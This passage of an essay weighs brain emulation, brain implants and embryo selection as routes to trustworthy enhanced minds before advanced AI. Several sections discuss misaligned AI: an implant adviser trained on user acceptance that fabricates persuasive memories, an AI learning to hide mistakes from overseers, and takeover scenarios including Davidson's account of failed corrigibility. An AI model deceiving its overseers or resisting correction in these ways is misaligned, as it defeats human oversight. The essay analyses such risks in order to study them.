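Some real drugs show how specific the effects might be. Many people with Parkinson's disease take dopamine agonists, which imitate dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to learn from reward. Weintraub and colleagues (2010) examined 3,090 patients and found problems such as compulsive gambling, shopping or sex in 17% of those taking these drugs, compared with 7% of those who were not. Patients with these problems can still talk, reason and remember who they are. The difference in rates alone doesn't prove that the drugs were responsible, but the behaviour often fades when doctors reduce the dose.

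A simple model of learning shows why such an error would persist. Let $V$ be how likely Ruth thinks she is to win a certain bet, and $p$ her true chance. After each win, $V$ moves a small fraction of the way towards 1, and after each loss it moves the same fraction of the way towards 0, so over time it settles near $p$. Now suppose her emulation learns 10% more strongly from wins than from losses. Its estimate settles where the upward and downward pushes balance:

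$$1.1\,p\,(1-V) = (1-p)\,V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{1.1\,p}{1.1\,p + (1-p)}$$

If she really wins 48% of the time, $V$ settles at 50.4%, so a bet that is slightly against her looks slightly in her favour. If she makes it a thousand times at even odds, staking $100 each time, she loses $4,000 on average. Losing doesn't correct her estimate, because the fault is in how she learns from losses.

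An emulation that gambles too much is mostly a danger to itself. An error in how it learns from other people's distress, or from flattery, would be much worse. A reader's comment on *Superintelligence 14* objects to augmentation for this reason, arguing that small imperfections in an emulated mind would accumulate. The comment supports this with an unsourced figure about brain conditions among American prisoners, but there is better evidence that a person's character can be impaired without a loss of intelligence. Anderson and colleagues (1999) studied two adults who had suffered damage to the front of the brain before they were sixteen months old. Both had normal basic mental abilities, but their social behaviour was severely impaired and their moral reasoning was poor.

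Human character tolerates a lot of variation in the brain. People's dopamine systems differ, and some people sleep badly or take antidepressants for years, yet most remain decent. So an emulation may not need to be perfect to be safe. But all of that variation is within the range that living brains produce. A wrong equation could put an emulation outside that range, and nobody knows how much error its character could tolerate.

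Engineers who don't know the true learning rules may be tempted to fill the gap by training, as modellers did for the fly's visual system. They might adjust a program until Ruth's emulation learned lists of words and new software as quickly as she used to. Many different rules would pass those tests, and most would not be the human ones. The engineers could also test whether the emulation was like Ruth, but such tests are harder to design, and even the language model trained on her diary might pass some of them.

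For the first half-minute, such an emulation might be almost exactly Ruth, because its behaviour would depend mainly on circuits copied from her brain. Over the next year, the trained rules would rewrite those circuits. It would get better at its job, but by learning in a way that no human does. The reason to trust it was that it was a copy of a person, and that reason gets weaker with every gap that engineers fill by training. They would have built something partly human and partly ordinary AI, and AI developers could borrow the useful parts. The engineers would then need to test its safety as they would for any other AI.

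### An adviser inside the head

An implant leaves the living brain in place, so human values remain without anyone having to copy them. But the program that the implant links to the brain is an AI built from scratch. Somebody still has to align that AI, because connecting it to a person's brain does not align it.

The usual safeguard with an AI adviser is that a person reviews its proposals and rejects the bad ones. Suppose one proposal in ten would be bad for Ruth by her own standards. If she evaluates each one by herself, she might approve 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Only about 2.3% of the proposals she approves would then be bad, so her approval is good evidence that a proposal is good. Now suppose the program also supplies the memories and arguments she uses to evaluate each proposal. They all feel right to her, and she approves 95% of both the good and the bad proposals.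 Then 10% of the proposals she approves are bad, the same as if she had approved proposals at random.

This can happen even if the program has no hostile aims. If its developers trained it on whether users accept its advice, it would learn to give advice that users accept, and to supply whatever memories make that advice look wise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues more generally that human evaluators have so far been able to spot and penalise bad behaviour in AI, but that this protection breaks down as systems become better than people at the tasks being checked. For Ruth it could break down sooner, because the system she is checking also helps her check it.

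An enhanced person might not notice that a wish was not her own. Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. The participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, many explained why they preferred the face they had turned down a few seconds earlier. People can evidently defend a choice they did not make, although the preference in this experiment was trivial.

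Electrodes can also produce a wish directly. Desmurget and colleagues (2009) stimulated part of the parietal cortex in patients who were awake during surgery. The patients reported a strong desire to move a hand, arm or foot. With stronger stimulation, they believed they had moved it, although their muscles had not contracted. This shows that an urge can come from a device and still feel like one's own, though wanting to move an arm is much simpler than wanting to sell a house.

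One sensible precaution is to ask the person again with the device off. Leentjens and colleagues (2004) described a Dutch man with Parkinson's disease whose brain stimulator allowed him to move but made him manic. With it off, he could think clearly but was stuck in bed. His doctors asked him what he wanted while it was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric ward. Ruth could adopt a rule that no large decision takes effect until she has approved it with her program disconnected.

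This would work well in the early years. But by the time the program does 99% of her computing, it may hold most of what she needs to understand the decision. With the program paused, she would be independent of it but might not be able to follow the question. A second program from a different company could explain the choice to her, which would help unless the companies had trained their programs in the same way and given them the same faults.

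A device that only reads Ruth's brain could make alignment easier, as supporters of merging might argue, because a program using it would learn far more about what she wants than one that reads her messages. If the device can also write to her brain, a program rewarded for making her feel satisfied could produce that feeling directly, which may be easier than giving her what she wants. Read-only devices are therefore safer, but they cannot take part in her thinking as a full merge would require.

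### Are cleverer people better people?

Children from selected or edited embryos are the easiest to trust to have human values. They would have living human brains, so nobody would have to get a learning rule right, and they would grow up over about eighteen years with parents and school friends, like everyone else. The remaining doubt is whether raising intelligence also changes how people behave.

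On average, people who do well on intelligence tests commit fewer violent crimes. Frisell and colleagues (2012) compared the test scores of 700,514 Swedish men with their later criminal records and found that men with lower scores had more convictions for violence. The link was only about half as strong between full brothers. Much of the link therefore seems to come from things brothers share, such as their home, which embryo selection would not change. Cleverer offenders may also be better at avoiding conviction.

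Experiments on cooperation suggest why intelligence might help. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) sorted people by their scores on a reasoning test and had each group play a repeated game in which cheating brings a gain now but a larger loss later. The higher-scoring groups came to cooperate much more. The difference was large mainly in games where short-run and long-run gains conflicted, which suggests that the high scorers were better at seeing that cooperation would benefit them. This trait is useful in a neighbour but less reassuring in someone so powerful that they would gain from cheating in the long run too.

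The nastier traits seem to be unrelated to intelligence. O'Boyle and colleagues (2013) pooled 48 samples and found no consistent relationship between general mental ability and the "dark triad" of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). Plenty of clever people have these traits. The psychologist Gustave Gilbert tested the Nazi leaders awaiting trial at Nuremberg and found an average IQ of about 128.

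Selection for intelligence would thus probably produce people who are about as moral as the rest of us, perhaps slightly more law-abiding, and better at whatever they decide to do. This is not very worrying if they gain only a few IQ points. Repeated selection might bring much larger gains, and there is no evidence about the character of people that intelligent because none have ever lived.

### A hundred small edits

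Suppose engineers make a perfect emulation of Ruth and give her the tools to edit herself. She cares equally about her brother and her work and wants to keep it that way, but she would like to concentrate better. Her first edit makes her less distractible. It also reduces the weight she gives her brother by 3%, because worrying about him was one of her distractions. She compares herself with the version she saved that morning to check for side effects. Her tests can only detect changes of 5% or more, so she finds nothing wrong and keeps the edit.

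The new Ruth then makes a similar edit and checks it the same way. After $n$ edits, the weight she gives her brother is $0.97^n$ times its original value.

| Edits | Weight on her brother | Change since the last version | Change since the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.94 | 3% | 6% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 3% | 26% |
| 23 | 0.50 | 3% | 50% |
| 50 | 0.22 | 3% | 78% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 3% | 95% |

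By the hundredth edit she has almost stopped caring about him. Every version of her approved the next, and none was careless by the standards of its own tests. The mind that would have been horrified no longer exists, so the change may not bother her.

The damage is this large because every edit pushes in the same direction. If each edit were as likely to raise the weight by 3% as to lower it, the changes would mostly cancel, and after a hundred edits the weight would typically be about 30% higher or lower. Her reason for editing herself therefore matters. If she tries out changes from curiosity, their side effects will go in different directions, but if she keeps editing for productivity, she will tend to lose whatever gets in the way of it. *A path to human autonomy*, an essay that supports turning people into digital beings, raises the same concern as Bostrom, that competition could do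 this to whole populations of such minds.

The table also suggests an easy remedy, comparing each version with the original. That test would flag a problem at the second edit. Ruth could save a copy of herself and let it veto changes, which no biological person can do.

Such a veto would also block improvements. At twenty, Ruth might have vetoed much of what she became by fifty, and she might have been wrong. If a society had given its original minds a permanent veto two centuries ago, some of those minds would have been slave owners. Measuring how much someone has changed can't show whether she has matured or drifted. A workable rule might let the saved copy delay a change, hear the reasons for it, and decide after discussion. But once the edited Ruth is much cleverer than the saved copy, she could probably talk the copy into anything.

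Self-editing requires Ruth to know roughly what an edit does. A laboratory that didn't understand emulations could still improve them by trial and error. It could make ten thousand copies with random alterations, give them all a reasoning test, keep the best ten, and repeat. No version of Ruth would have approved the changes, and the test wouldn't measure what the copies cared about. If some of the highest scorers were cold or obsessive, the laboratory would be breeding for those traits without knowing it.

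### A human mind in a thousand copies

Even a perfect copy of a human mind, with values that never drift, could seize power, as ordinary humans have done throughout history. Bostrom comments on the hope that emulations would inherit human motives: "Depending on one's views on human nature, this might or might not be reassuring."

At present, a coup needs hundreds of people, and any of them can refuse to take part or reveal the plot. In August 1991, officers of the Soviet commando unit Alpha refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Suppose a plot needs 500 people and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. But if the 500 are new copies of one person, nearly all of them will make the same decision. If that person is 99% likely to go along with the plot, the chance that it stays secret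 is also close to 99%.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the same danger for automated armies and civil services, which could free a dictator from depending on supporters who might desert. The groups of loyal copies that Shulman described could serve the same purpose, and he too warned that they might override human values. Speed adds to the problem. In an interview introduced by Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that checks and balances developed over centuries at human speed will simply carry over to much faster minds. If emulations ran at five times human speed, they would have the equivalent of five months to prepare for a ruling that took a court one month.

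Choosing trustworthy people to go first would help, but the role would attract people who would abuse its power. If one person in a hundred would abuse it, and those people are twenty times as likely as others to apply, they make up about 17% of the applicants. Leaders of companies and governments would be well placed to go first, and most of them have already been through this kind of selection. We also can't tell from anyone's past how they would behave as a thousand copies, because no one has ever been copied.

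It is less obvious whether this would be worse than a takeover by misaligned AI. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a note he describes as rough, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking it would be. He compares AI systems with humans who use AI to take over, but most of the argument applies to emulations.

Davidson starts with training. Evolution often rewarded our ancestors for selfishness and cruelty, and people still often get away with both. Developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour, and they can watch a system far more closely than any society watches its members. Today's systems seem kinder and more patient than most people. He therefore expects the average future AI to meet human moral standards better than the average human does.

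But neither an average AI nor an average human would take over, so he then considers what a takeover would imply about whoever did it. If an AI did it, some of its training must have failed. He suspects the main failure would be in corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, and its other values might still be fairly good. A human who took over would be more likely than most to have dark-triad traits. Humans can also be vengeful and sadistic, which AI systems have less reason to be. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to be competent enough to avoid huge mistakes afterwards, though a human who took AI advice might avoid them too.

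Davidson's argument is weak where it relies on how pleasantly present systems behave. He notes that developers may do far more of their future training on automated tasks, which reward getting things done rather than kindness. He also accepts that an AI's values are more uncertain than a person's. Nearly everyone, including most tyrants, likes food, friends and music. A tyrant would probably want some people around, whereas an AI with strange goals might have no use for them. But it is hard to see why such an AI would bother to torture anyone. Minds that began as human therefore look safer than AI if the main fear is extinction, but less safe if it is cruelty.

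An emulated ruler could combine a human's grudges with a machine's lifespan. Many harsh regimes have softened when the dictator died, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin, but a ruler with backups never needs to die. Still, Bostrom thinks emulations would have less of an advantage over everyone else than a superintelligent AI would, because they would pull ahead in speed and numbers but not in the quality of their thinking. People could therefore still understand their plans.

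Davidson compares how bad a human or an AI takeover would be if it happened, but the likelihood of each also matters. Suppose a human takeover would be 1.5 times as bad as an AI takeover. Replacing a 9% chance of an AI takeover with a 5% chance of a human one would then be an improvement, since 1.5 times 5 is 7.5, which is less than 9. Replacing it with a 7% chance of a human takeover would make things worse, since 1.5 times 7 is 10.5. Nobody can estimate these probabilities well enough to tell whether emulation would make things better or worse.

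### Hacked implants and stolen minds

A trustworthy person with an implant is safe only if she controls it. In 2008 Halperin and colleagues showed that they could reprogram a common heart defibrillator by radio from a few centimetres away and make it deliver a shock. The manufacturer had not designed it to resist an attack. Someone who broke into a device that writes to Ruth's brain could do subtler things, such as making her feel uneasy whenever she thought about a certain candidate or colleague, and she would have no obvious reason to suspect the implant.

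People may also misuse access to their own minds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical religious believer who uses neuroscience or a brain interface to make their own faith almost impossible to change, and then does the same to their children. This involves no hacking, and the believer would say the change had made them more themselves.

Thieves could also copy an emulation. Storing one human mind would take about 3 petabytes, which a thief could copy in less than three days over a connection of 100 gigabits a second, and the original might never know. Running the copy would require thousands of chips, so the thieves would probably be governments or large companies rather than individuals.

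Whoever held the copy could question it, restore the saved version if one approach failed, and try another. Unlike a prisoner, the copy would not remember earlier attempts and would have no reason to grow suspicious. Suppose each approach has a one in a thousand chance of making Ruth give up a password. After 3,000 attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is $1 - 0.999^{3000}$, or about 95%. Good character does not protect against this, so an emulation's loyalty depends partly on how well someone guards the file.

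### What defenders would do about it

People who favour these routes know about most of the dangers and have some reasonable proposals. One is to emulate animals first. Researchers could train a mouse to run a maze, scan its brain, and test whether the emulation still knows the maze. Over the following months, they could check whether an emulated timid mouse stays timid and keeps learning at a mouse's pace, and compare its changes with the normal range in a group of living mice. This is the right way to catch faults in the learning rules before anybody runs a human emulation, including slow faults if the tests last long enough. But the tests would reveal little about honesty, or about how a mind behaves when it has power over others.

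Human emulations could then start slowly, and for the first few years they might run at ordinary speed, with no copies and no control over anything important, while friends and psychologists watched for changes. How far anyone may pause or correct an emulation that objects depends partly on its rights. A slow start would reveal a gambling problem or growing coldness, but not someone like Ames, who knew he was being watched and behaved accordingly. It would also be expensive, because the chips would cost just as much while the company gave up the speed and copying that made the emulations valuable.

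Scanning many different people would address a separate danger, that of a takeover. Five hundred emulations, each of a different person, could refuse orders and report plots, much as soldiers and officials can now. This would probably be the best protection, provided that nobody could secretly make more copies of one of them. It would not protect against an error in the learning rules that all of them share.

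*A path to human autonomy* proposes limits on how fast and how far people may modify themselves, together with an "intelligence ladder" on which each level of mind can understand the levels just above and below it. Unenhanced people would be on the lowest rung, connected to the most powerful minds through the rungs in between. The ladder is attractive but has the same weakness as Ruth's hundred edits. If each rung can miss a 3% loss in the rung above, then ten rungs up the loss may be 26%, and the people at the bottom have no way to check for themselves. It would be safer to have fewer rungs and to let minds from the bottom question those at the top with help from several rungs in between.

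Someone would have to enforce all of these limits. The essay predicts that some people will modify themselves for an advantage whatever the risks, and it calls for governance strong enough to stop anyone from doing so to seize power. It also expresses hope that digital people who started improving themselves early could contain a rogue AI that started late. But these enforcers would themselves have to be fast, numerous and heavily modified. A developer worried about its AI can at least refuse to give it weapons or the power to change itself, whereas emulations that police the world would need both.

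## Could these routes arrive in time to matter, and should they be hastened?

Minds that began as human can help with the arrival of advanced AI only if they exist before it, or soon enough afterwards to influence what happens. On most forecasts, they will be late. Governments and donors could try to speed up their development, but some people who would welcome a human emulation think funding the research would do harm.

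### The forecasts side by side

Schons, writing for Asimov Press, gives the most detailed dates for emulation. He expects an accurate model of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young fish's, within three to eight years, given roughly $100 million of concentrated funding. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50, which would delay a human emulation to as late as the late 2090s. He is forecasting a generic brain assembled from many individuals' data, so an emulation of a particular person such as Ruth would come later. In the Allen Institute article *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Muir says a human emulation is "likely a few decades away", which fits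 almost any of Schons's dates for one.

Implants have no comparable forecast. Nobody can yet write a fact into a brain, though Kurzweil expects people to connect their brains to the cloud in the 2030s. If Neuralink's pivotal trial takes three or four years, its medical device might go on sale around 2030. Trials in healthy people would probably come afterwards, so the late 2030s is an optimistic date for even a modest enhancement. Children born from embryos selected now would start research careers in the mid-2050s.

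Forecasts for AI depend heavily on definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It reports that forecasts from prediction markets and models based on computing power centre on the 2030s, while some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers gave 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The survey predates most of the AI systems that people now use at work.

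Newer forecasts still disagree. In July 2026, the forecast on the site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as its expert panel's median, using a demanding definition of AGI and assuming it arrives before 2100.

| | Early date | Late date | What has to happen first |
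|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 2027–2030 | 2050 | Continued progress in AI |
| Generic human emulation | Late 2040s | 2090s or later | Success with a fly or fish, then a mouse |
| Implant that shares in a person's thinking | 2030s | No serious forecast | A way to write specific content into the brain |
| Researchers from selected embryos | Mid-2050s | 2060s, with repeated selection | The children grow up |

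Emulation will arrive before AGI only if it progresses as quickly as optimists expect and AI progresses as slowly as pessimists expect. That combination is less likely than it looks, because the two forecasts are connected. If AI stalled for technical reasons, neuroscientists would lose much of the help they hope to get from it. If AI were slowed deliberately, however, some of the money and talent now going into it might move to brain emulation.

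### Why a year might pass even with superhuman help

Very capable AI might instead develop emulations. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on LessWrong, a forum with many posts about AI risk, argues that this would take about a year or more. AI could trace neurons and design experiments very quickly, but people or robots would still have to grow cells, fix and slice tissue, and wait for chemicals to soak in. Several of these steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

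| Step | Time | Why it has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons change with use | 3–12 months | Each batch of lab-grown neurons takes 1–3 months to mature |
| Emulate at least one mouse | 2–4 months | The emulation needs the learning rules |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | A scan destroys the brain, so the method must already work |

These add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo's best case is about six months, if simulations replace most experiments and everything works the first time, but its realistic estimate is more than a year. Skipping the mouse would be reckless, because nobody can go back for more data if a human scan misses a protein that turns out to matter.

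The first step could be faster than the memo estimates. The memo counts a separate wait for each batch of neurons to mature, but a laboratory could start a new batch every week, before knowing which experiment would use it. It would then wait only once, rather than two to four times, unless one experiment's results meant that the next needed a kind of cell it had not grown. AI might also make some experiments unnecessary. Jain and Lichtman (2026) argue that AI will drive much of the coming progress in brain mapping, partly through models that predict what neural circuits do. If such models could fill in what a scan missed, fewer scans would fail.

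But the human scan could easily be slower. The fastest plausible method needs about 16,000 microscope-years, so it would take 96,000 microscopes to finish in two months or 48,000 to finish in four. Manufacturers make only a few hundred comparable microscopes a year. According to the memo, these are fairly simple instruments, but somebody would still have to build the factories and find the parts.

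The memo's author doubts that a superintelligence could find a completely different way to scan a brain, because any method must extract petabytes of detail from 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue, but admits to not having tried very hard to think of one. This is the least secure part of the argument, since it is much easier to say how long today's chemistry takes than to rule out inventions by a far more intelligent system.

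Testing takes time too. In an emulation running at five times normal speed, an error in the learning rules that would normally take a year to show takes ten weeks, and one that would take ten years takes two. A year is therefore a reasonable guess for an emulation that can hold a conversation, but too short for one that anybody should trust with decisions about AI. By the time an emulation could be trusted, AI might have advanced much further, and it would probably do most work far more cheaply.

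### If AI slows down

AI progress could slow as the easy gains run out. According to a passage reproduced by Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation, companies are making one-time gains by spending vastly more on computing. On this view, AGI might be a long way off if that spending doesn't produce it in the next five to ten years. Emulation research would then be a hedge against AI stalling.

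The hedge would be cheap compared with spending on AI. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year. But laboratories need time to hire and train people, and according to the LessWrong memo, extra money would have basically no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away.

Governments could also deliberately halt AI development, and the timing matters a great deal. If they halted it after very capable AI existed and let that AI do brain research, the halt might need to last only a year or two. If they halted it earlier, human researchers would have to do most of the research over decades. The table shows the chance that a halt lasts long enough, given different yearly risks of it collapsing.

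| Length of halt | 2% risk a year | 5% risk a year | 10% risk a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (emulation with very capable AI helping) | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 20 years (Schons's optimistic human date) | 67% | 36% | 12% |
| 30 years (selected children finish doctorates) | 55% | 21% | 4% |

A halt also gives donors a reason to pay for emulation research in advance, though perhaps a weak one. The memo estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would bring the first human emulation forward by about 0.3 months, or nine days, because AI would soon redo most of the work. Those nine days matter only if the halt collapses during them. Let $T$ be the time needed to build an emulation and $\Delta$ the time saved. If the halt is equally likely to collapse in any month, the chance that the saving makes the difference is at most

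$$\frac{\Delta}{eT} = \frac{0.3}{2.718 \times 12} \approx 0.9\%$$

The memo then multiplies a more typical 0.3% by a 1% chance that emulations are useful and the world agrees to a halt, and by an assumed ten-percentage-point reduction in existential risk if they arrive in time. This gives a three-in-a-million reduction in existential risk for $100 million. The author acknowledges that most of these inputs are guesses.

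The calculation is different for an early halt, because no AI later redoes the work. If a large programme cut two years off a twenty-year project, the same formula gives a value of up to 4%. But in a halt that long, people could also start the programme after the halt began.

### Stopping AI to make people cleverer

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want an early halt to AI development. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They call for a treaty under which inspectors would monitor any group of more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024, and for a ban on publishing research that makes AI more efficient. They think alignment is too hard for today's researchers, and suggest using the halt to make some people clever enough to solve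 it.

Supporters of human genetic engineering already have ties to people who worry about AI. Truthdig's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that the Berkeley Genomics Project brought together about 100 people in June 2025 to discuss subjects such as embryo editing and the experiences of exceptionally gifted children. They met at Lighthaven, a home base for the LessWrong online community. Three start-ups were then considering embryo editing, but one closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out.

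The biggest objection is that a halt would have to last about 30 years for selected children to grow up and finish their training. Even with a 2% risk of collapse each year, it would fail within that time in nearly half of cases. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted more than fifty years, which is encouraging, but four countries outside it have nuclear weapons, including North Korea, which had announced its withdrawal from the treaty. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, a single defector could be fatal. It would help inspectors that only a few factories make the most advanced chips.

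The limit on chips would also have to tighten over time. If the computing power needed for a dangerous AI halved every five years, after thirty years inspectors would have to watch machines with 1/64 as much of it. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing needed for language models to reach a given level of performance had recently been halving about every eight months. This is presumably why Yudkowsky and Soares want to restrict research as well as hardware.

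The proposed chip limit would hinder two of the three routes. An emulation needs at least 10,000 chips, over a thousand times the limit, so it would need an exemption, and inspectors would need to tell a brain model from an AI. Implants that connect people to AI would become less useful if the AI stopped improving. The rules would interfere least with embryo selection, which is the slowest route.

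Enhancement may also not be the main benefit of a thirty-year halt. Thirty years is longer than alignment research has existed as a field, and ordinary researchers might achieve a lot with it. Cleverer people might also build AI rather than make it safe. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that even poor odds are worth taking if the alternative is near-certain death, but that makes their plan hard to assess separately from their view of AI. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% would find it very hard to justify a thirty-year halt for the sake of enhancement.

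### What half an emulation could do

Researchers will make partial brain emulations before they emulate a whole person, and these need not talk or behave like people. One might be an accurate rule for how a certain kind of neuron learns. Opponents of hastening emulation worry that AI developers would run such a rule at enormous scale and train the result to be useful.

An emulation that deserves trust needs Ruth's patience with her brother as well as her ability to learn. An AI company might want only her ability to learn. People learn language from far fewer words than language models do, so whatever makes this possible would be extremely valuable. A research programme could therefore reproduce the ability to learn without the patience, give AI developers something powerful, and never produce a mind that anyone would trust.

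Companies are already interested in AI inspired by the human brain. Flourish, a start-up developing it, raised $500 million in June 2026, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). The full round is about as much as basic neuroscience receives worldwide in a year. The company hopes to use maps of real neurons to design AI that runs on 20 to 50 watts. Particle News' *Flourish raises $500 million to pursue low-power brain-inspired AI* notes that it has no product or revenue yet, so the funding shows what investors hope for but doesn't show that brain maps improve AI.

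An emulation project would struggle to keep dangerous results to itself, because it would need many people, who could take what they know to other jobs. It could not easily copy brains without understanding them, because affordable emulation depends on knowing which details to leave out. If it ignored the learning rules, the emulation would forget each conversation and would probably be about as useful as existing language models.

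In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes (2023) shares much of this worry but still wants better brain maps. He considers emulation before AGI desirable but unrealistic, because anyone trying to build an emulation would come to understand the brain along the way. He hopes scientists reverse-engineer the cortex later rather than sooner.

Byrnes defends connectomics because he thinks a wiring map would help most with circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and that understanding these would do more for alignment than for AI's abilities. These regions contain many small, specialised circuits that help produce drives such as hunger and fear, and perhaps the basis of sympathy. The cortex seems to use similar learning methods across much of its surface, so researchers might work them out without a complete map.

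In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose mapping the deep brain structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. They say existing maps of mammal brains leave out these structures, which might show developers how to design better rewards for AI. A reviewer of *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* suggests that an AI could also study a brain emulation to work out what people value.

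This is a plausible case for mapping the hypothalamus, but a weaker one for mapping the whole brain. Developers could use a circuit for sympathy only if their AI learned from rewards in a somewhat brain-like way. Some drives, such as curiosity, also make an agent more capable, and a company could copy those without copying sympathy.

The LessWrong memo tries to put a number on the danger. It guesses that neuroscience contributes about 3% of progress in AI, and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying these gives

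$$0.03 \times 0.07 \times 365 \approx 0.8 \text{ days}$$

The money would bring advanced AI forward by about a day, with a range of 0.2 to 4 days. The 3% is based on neuroscience's past influence on AI. Neuroscience strongly influenced the first neural networks and the networks that recognise images, but contributed nothing important to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

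Opponents would answer that neuroscience has contributed so little because nobody has yet understood a powerful learning rule in the brain. The estimate also treats emulation research like any other neuroscience, although one of its main aims is to find such rules. If emulation research were thirty times as useful to AI developers as the estimate assumes, the same $100 million would advance AI by about three weeks. Even without that adjustment, a $10 billion programme would advance AI by eleven weeks if the effect grew in proportion to the money.

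The memo therefore suggests that a modest grant for microscopes or neuron-tracing software is fairly safe, but that a crash programme to discover how synapses learn is much less so. Unfortunately, emulation needs those learning rules most, so donors who avoid most of the danger by paying only for maps and microscopes do little to bring a human emulation closer.

### Leakage from implants and embryos

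Brain implants could also help AI developers by supplying recordings for training, though the amounts are tiny so far. Neuralink has collected more than 50,000 hours. If people express about 10 bits of intended information a second, that is around 1.8 billion bits. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. At four characters a token and one bit a character, that is 60 trillion bits, over 30,000 times as much.

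A million users wearing implants for ten hours a day could match that in under six months. Much of what they produced would be ordinary words and clicks, which companies can already collect without surgery. Recordings of the brain activity that comes before the words might be more valuable. Dapello and colleagues (2023) trained a vision model to match recordings from monkeys' visual cortex, and it became harder to fool with doctored images and made choices more like people's. An implant that carried a large part of Ruth's reasoning would record far more than sight, and her supplier could use the recordings to build an AI that no longer needed her.

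The same data might help with alignment. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues (2017) used scalp electrodes to detect the signal people's brains produce when they see a robot make a mistake, and the robot used that signal to correct its choice. An AI that constantly received such signals could learn what people disapprove of without being told, but it might also learn to hide its mistakes from them.

Embryo selection reveals almost nothing about how brains compute, because a polygenic score predicts test results without explaining them. It could still speed up AI if the children grew up to work on it, but that would take decades. If the only concern were knowledge about brains leaking into AI development, embryo selection would be the safest route to hasten, emulation the most dangerous, and implants somewhere in between. Implants would become more dangerous as they recorded more of people's thinking.

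### Two transitions instead of one

Even if nothing leaked, getting emulation first might not make the world safer, because Bostrom's second transition, from emulations to AI, would still follow. A little algebra shows when his argument holds. Let $E$ be the risk of catastrophe from the first transition, $A$ the risk from AI if it comes without emulations, and $A'$ the risk from AI if emulations come first. Starting with emulations is better only when

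$$(1-E)(1-A') > 1-A, \qquad \text{or} \qquad A' < \frac{A-E}{1-E}$$

Suppose the arrival of emulations carries a 10% risk.

| Risk from AI without emulations | Risk from AI after emulations must fall below |
|---|---|
| 5% | Impossible |
| 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 90% | 89% |

Someone who puts the risk from AI at 20% needs emulations to cut it nearly in half, but someone who puts it at 90% needs only a tiny improvement. So the argument has little force for people as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares.

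It also fails if the second transition never happens, for example because emulations enforce a permanent ban on more advanced AI. Emulation would then only have to be less dangerous than AI, but the enforcers would need immense power, which would make the first transition riskier.

Emulations will probably be slow, expensive and few at first, given how many chips each would need. That could make the first transition quite safe, but a handful of slow emulations would also do little to reduce the risk from AI.

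If AI comes first, as most of the forecasts imply, the order Bostrom warns about never occurs. People might still want emulations later, and could build them with AI's help, but they would already have survived the AI transition without emulations.

Leakage changes the calculation for anyone trying to make emulation come first. Bostrom worried that a push for emulation might instead produce AI that borrows from the brain without being a copy of anybody. Suppose the risk is 50% from ordinary AI and 70% from this brain-inspired kind. Suppose also that a successful emulation carries a 10% risk of its own and cuts the later risk from AI to 30%, for a total of 37%. If the push ends in brain-inspired AI with probability $q$, hastening emulation reduces the risk when

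$$0.70\,q + 0.37\,(1-q) < 0.50$$

which means that $q$ must be below about 39%. The figures are only illustrative, but they show that a small chance of leakage need not rule out a push for emulation. A crash programme that spent most of its money on learning rules, with companies like Flourish ready to use whatever it found, could well exceed that limit.

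## Which laws already cover implants, embryos and brain models?

Lawmakers wrote most of the relevant rules for other purposes. Regulators treat implants as medical devices. Most countries with a policy on heritable gene editing forbid it, while laws on embryo selection vary widely. No statute seems to mention whole brain emulation, so courts would have to apply laws about software, personal data and dead bodies.

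### Treatment and enhancement

US law counts an implant as a medical device if its maker intends it to treat a disease or "to affect the structure or any function of the body". An implant that helped healthy people think faster would therefore need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), just as one for ALS patients does. As with Neuralink's implant, the maker would need the FDA's permission to test it on people, and would normally have to run a pivotal trial before applying to sell it. The statute directs reviewers to weigh "any probable benefit to health" against the risk of injury or illness.

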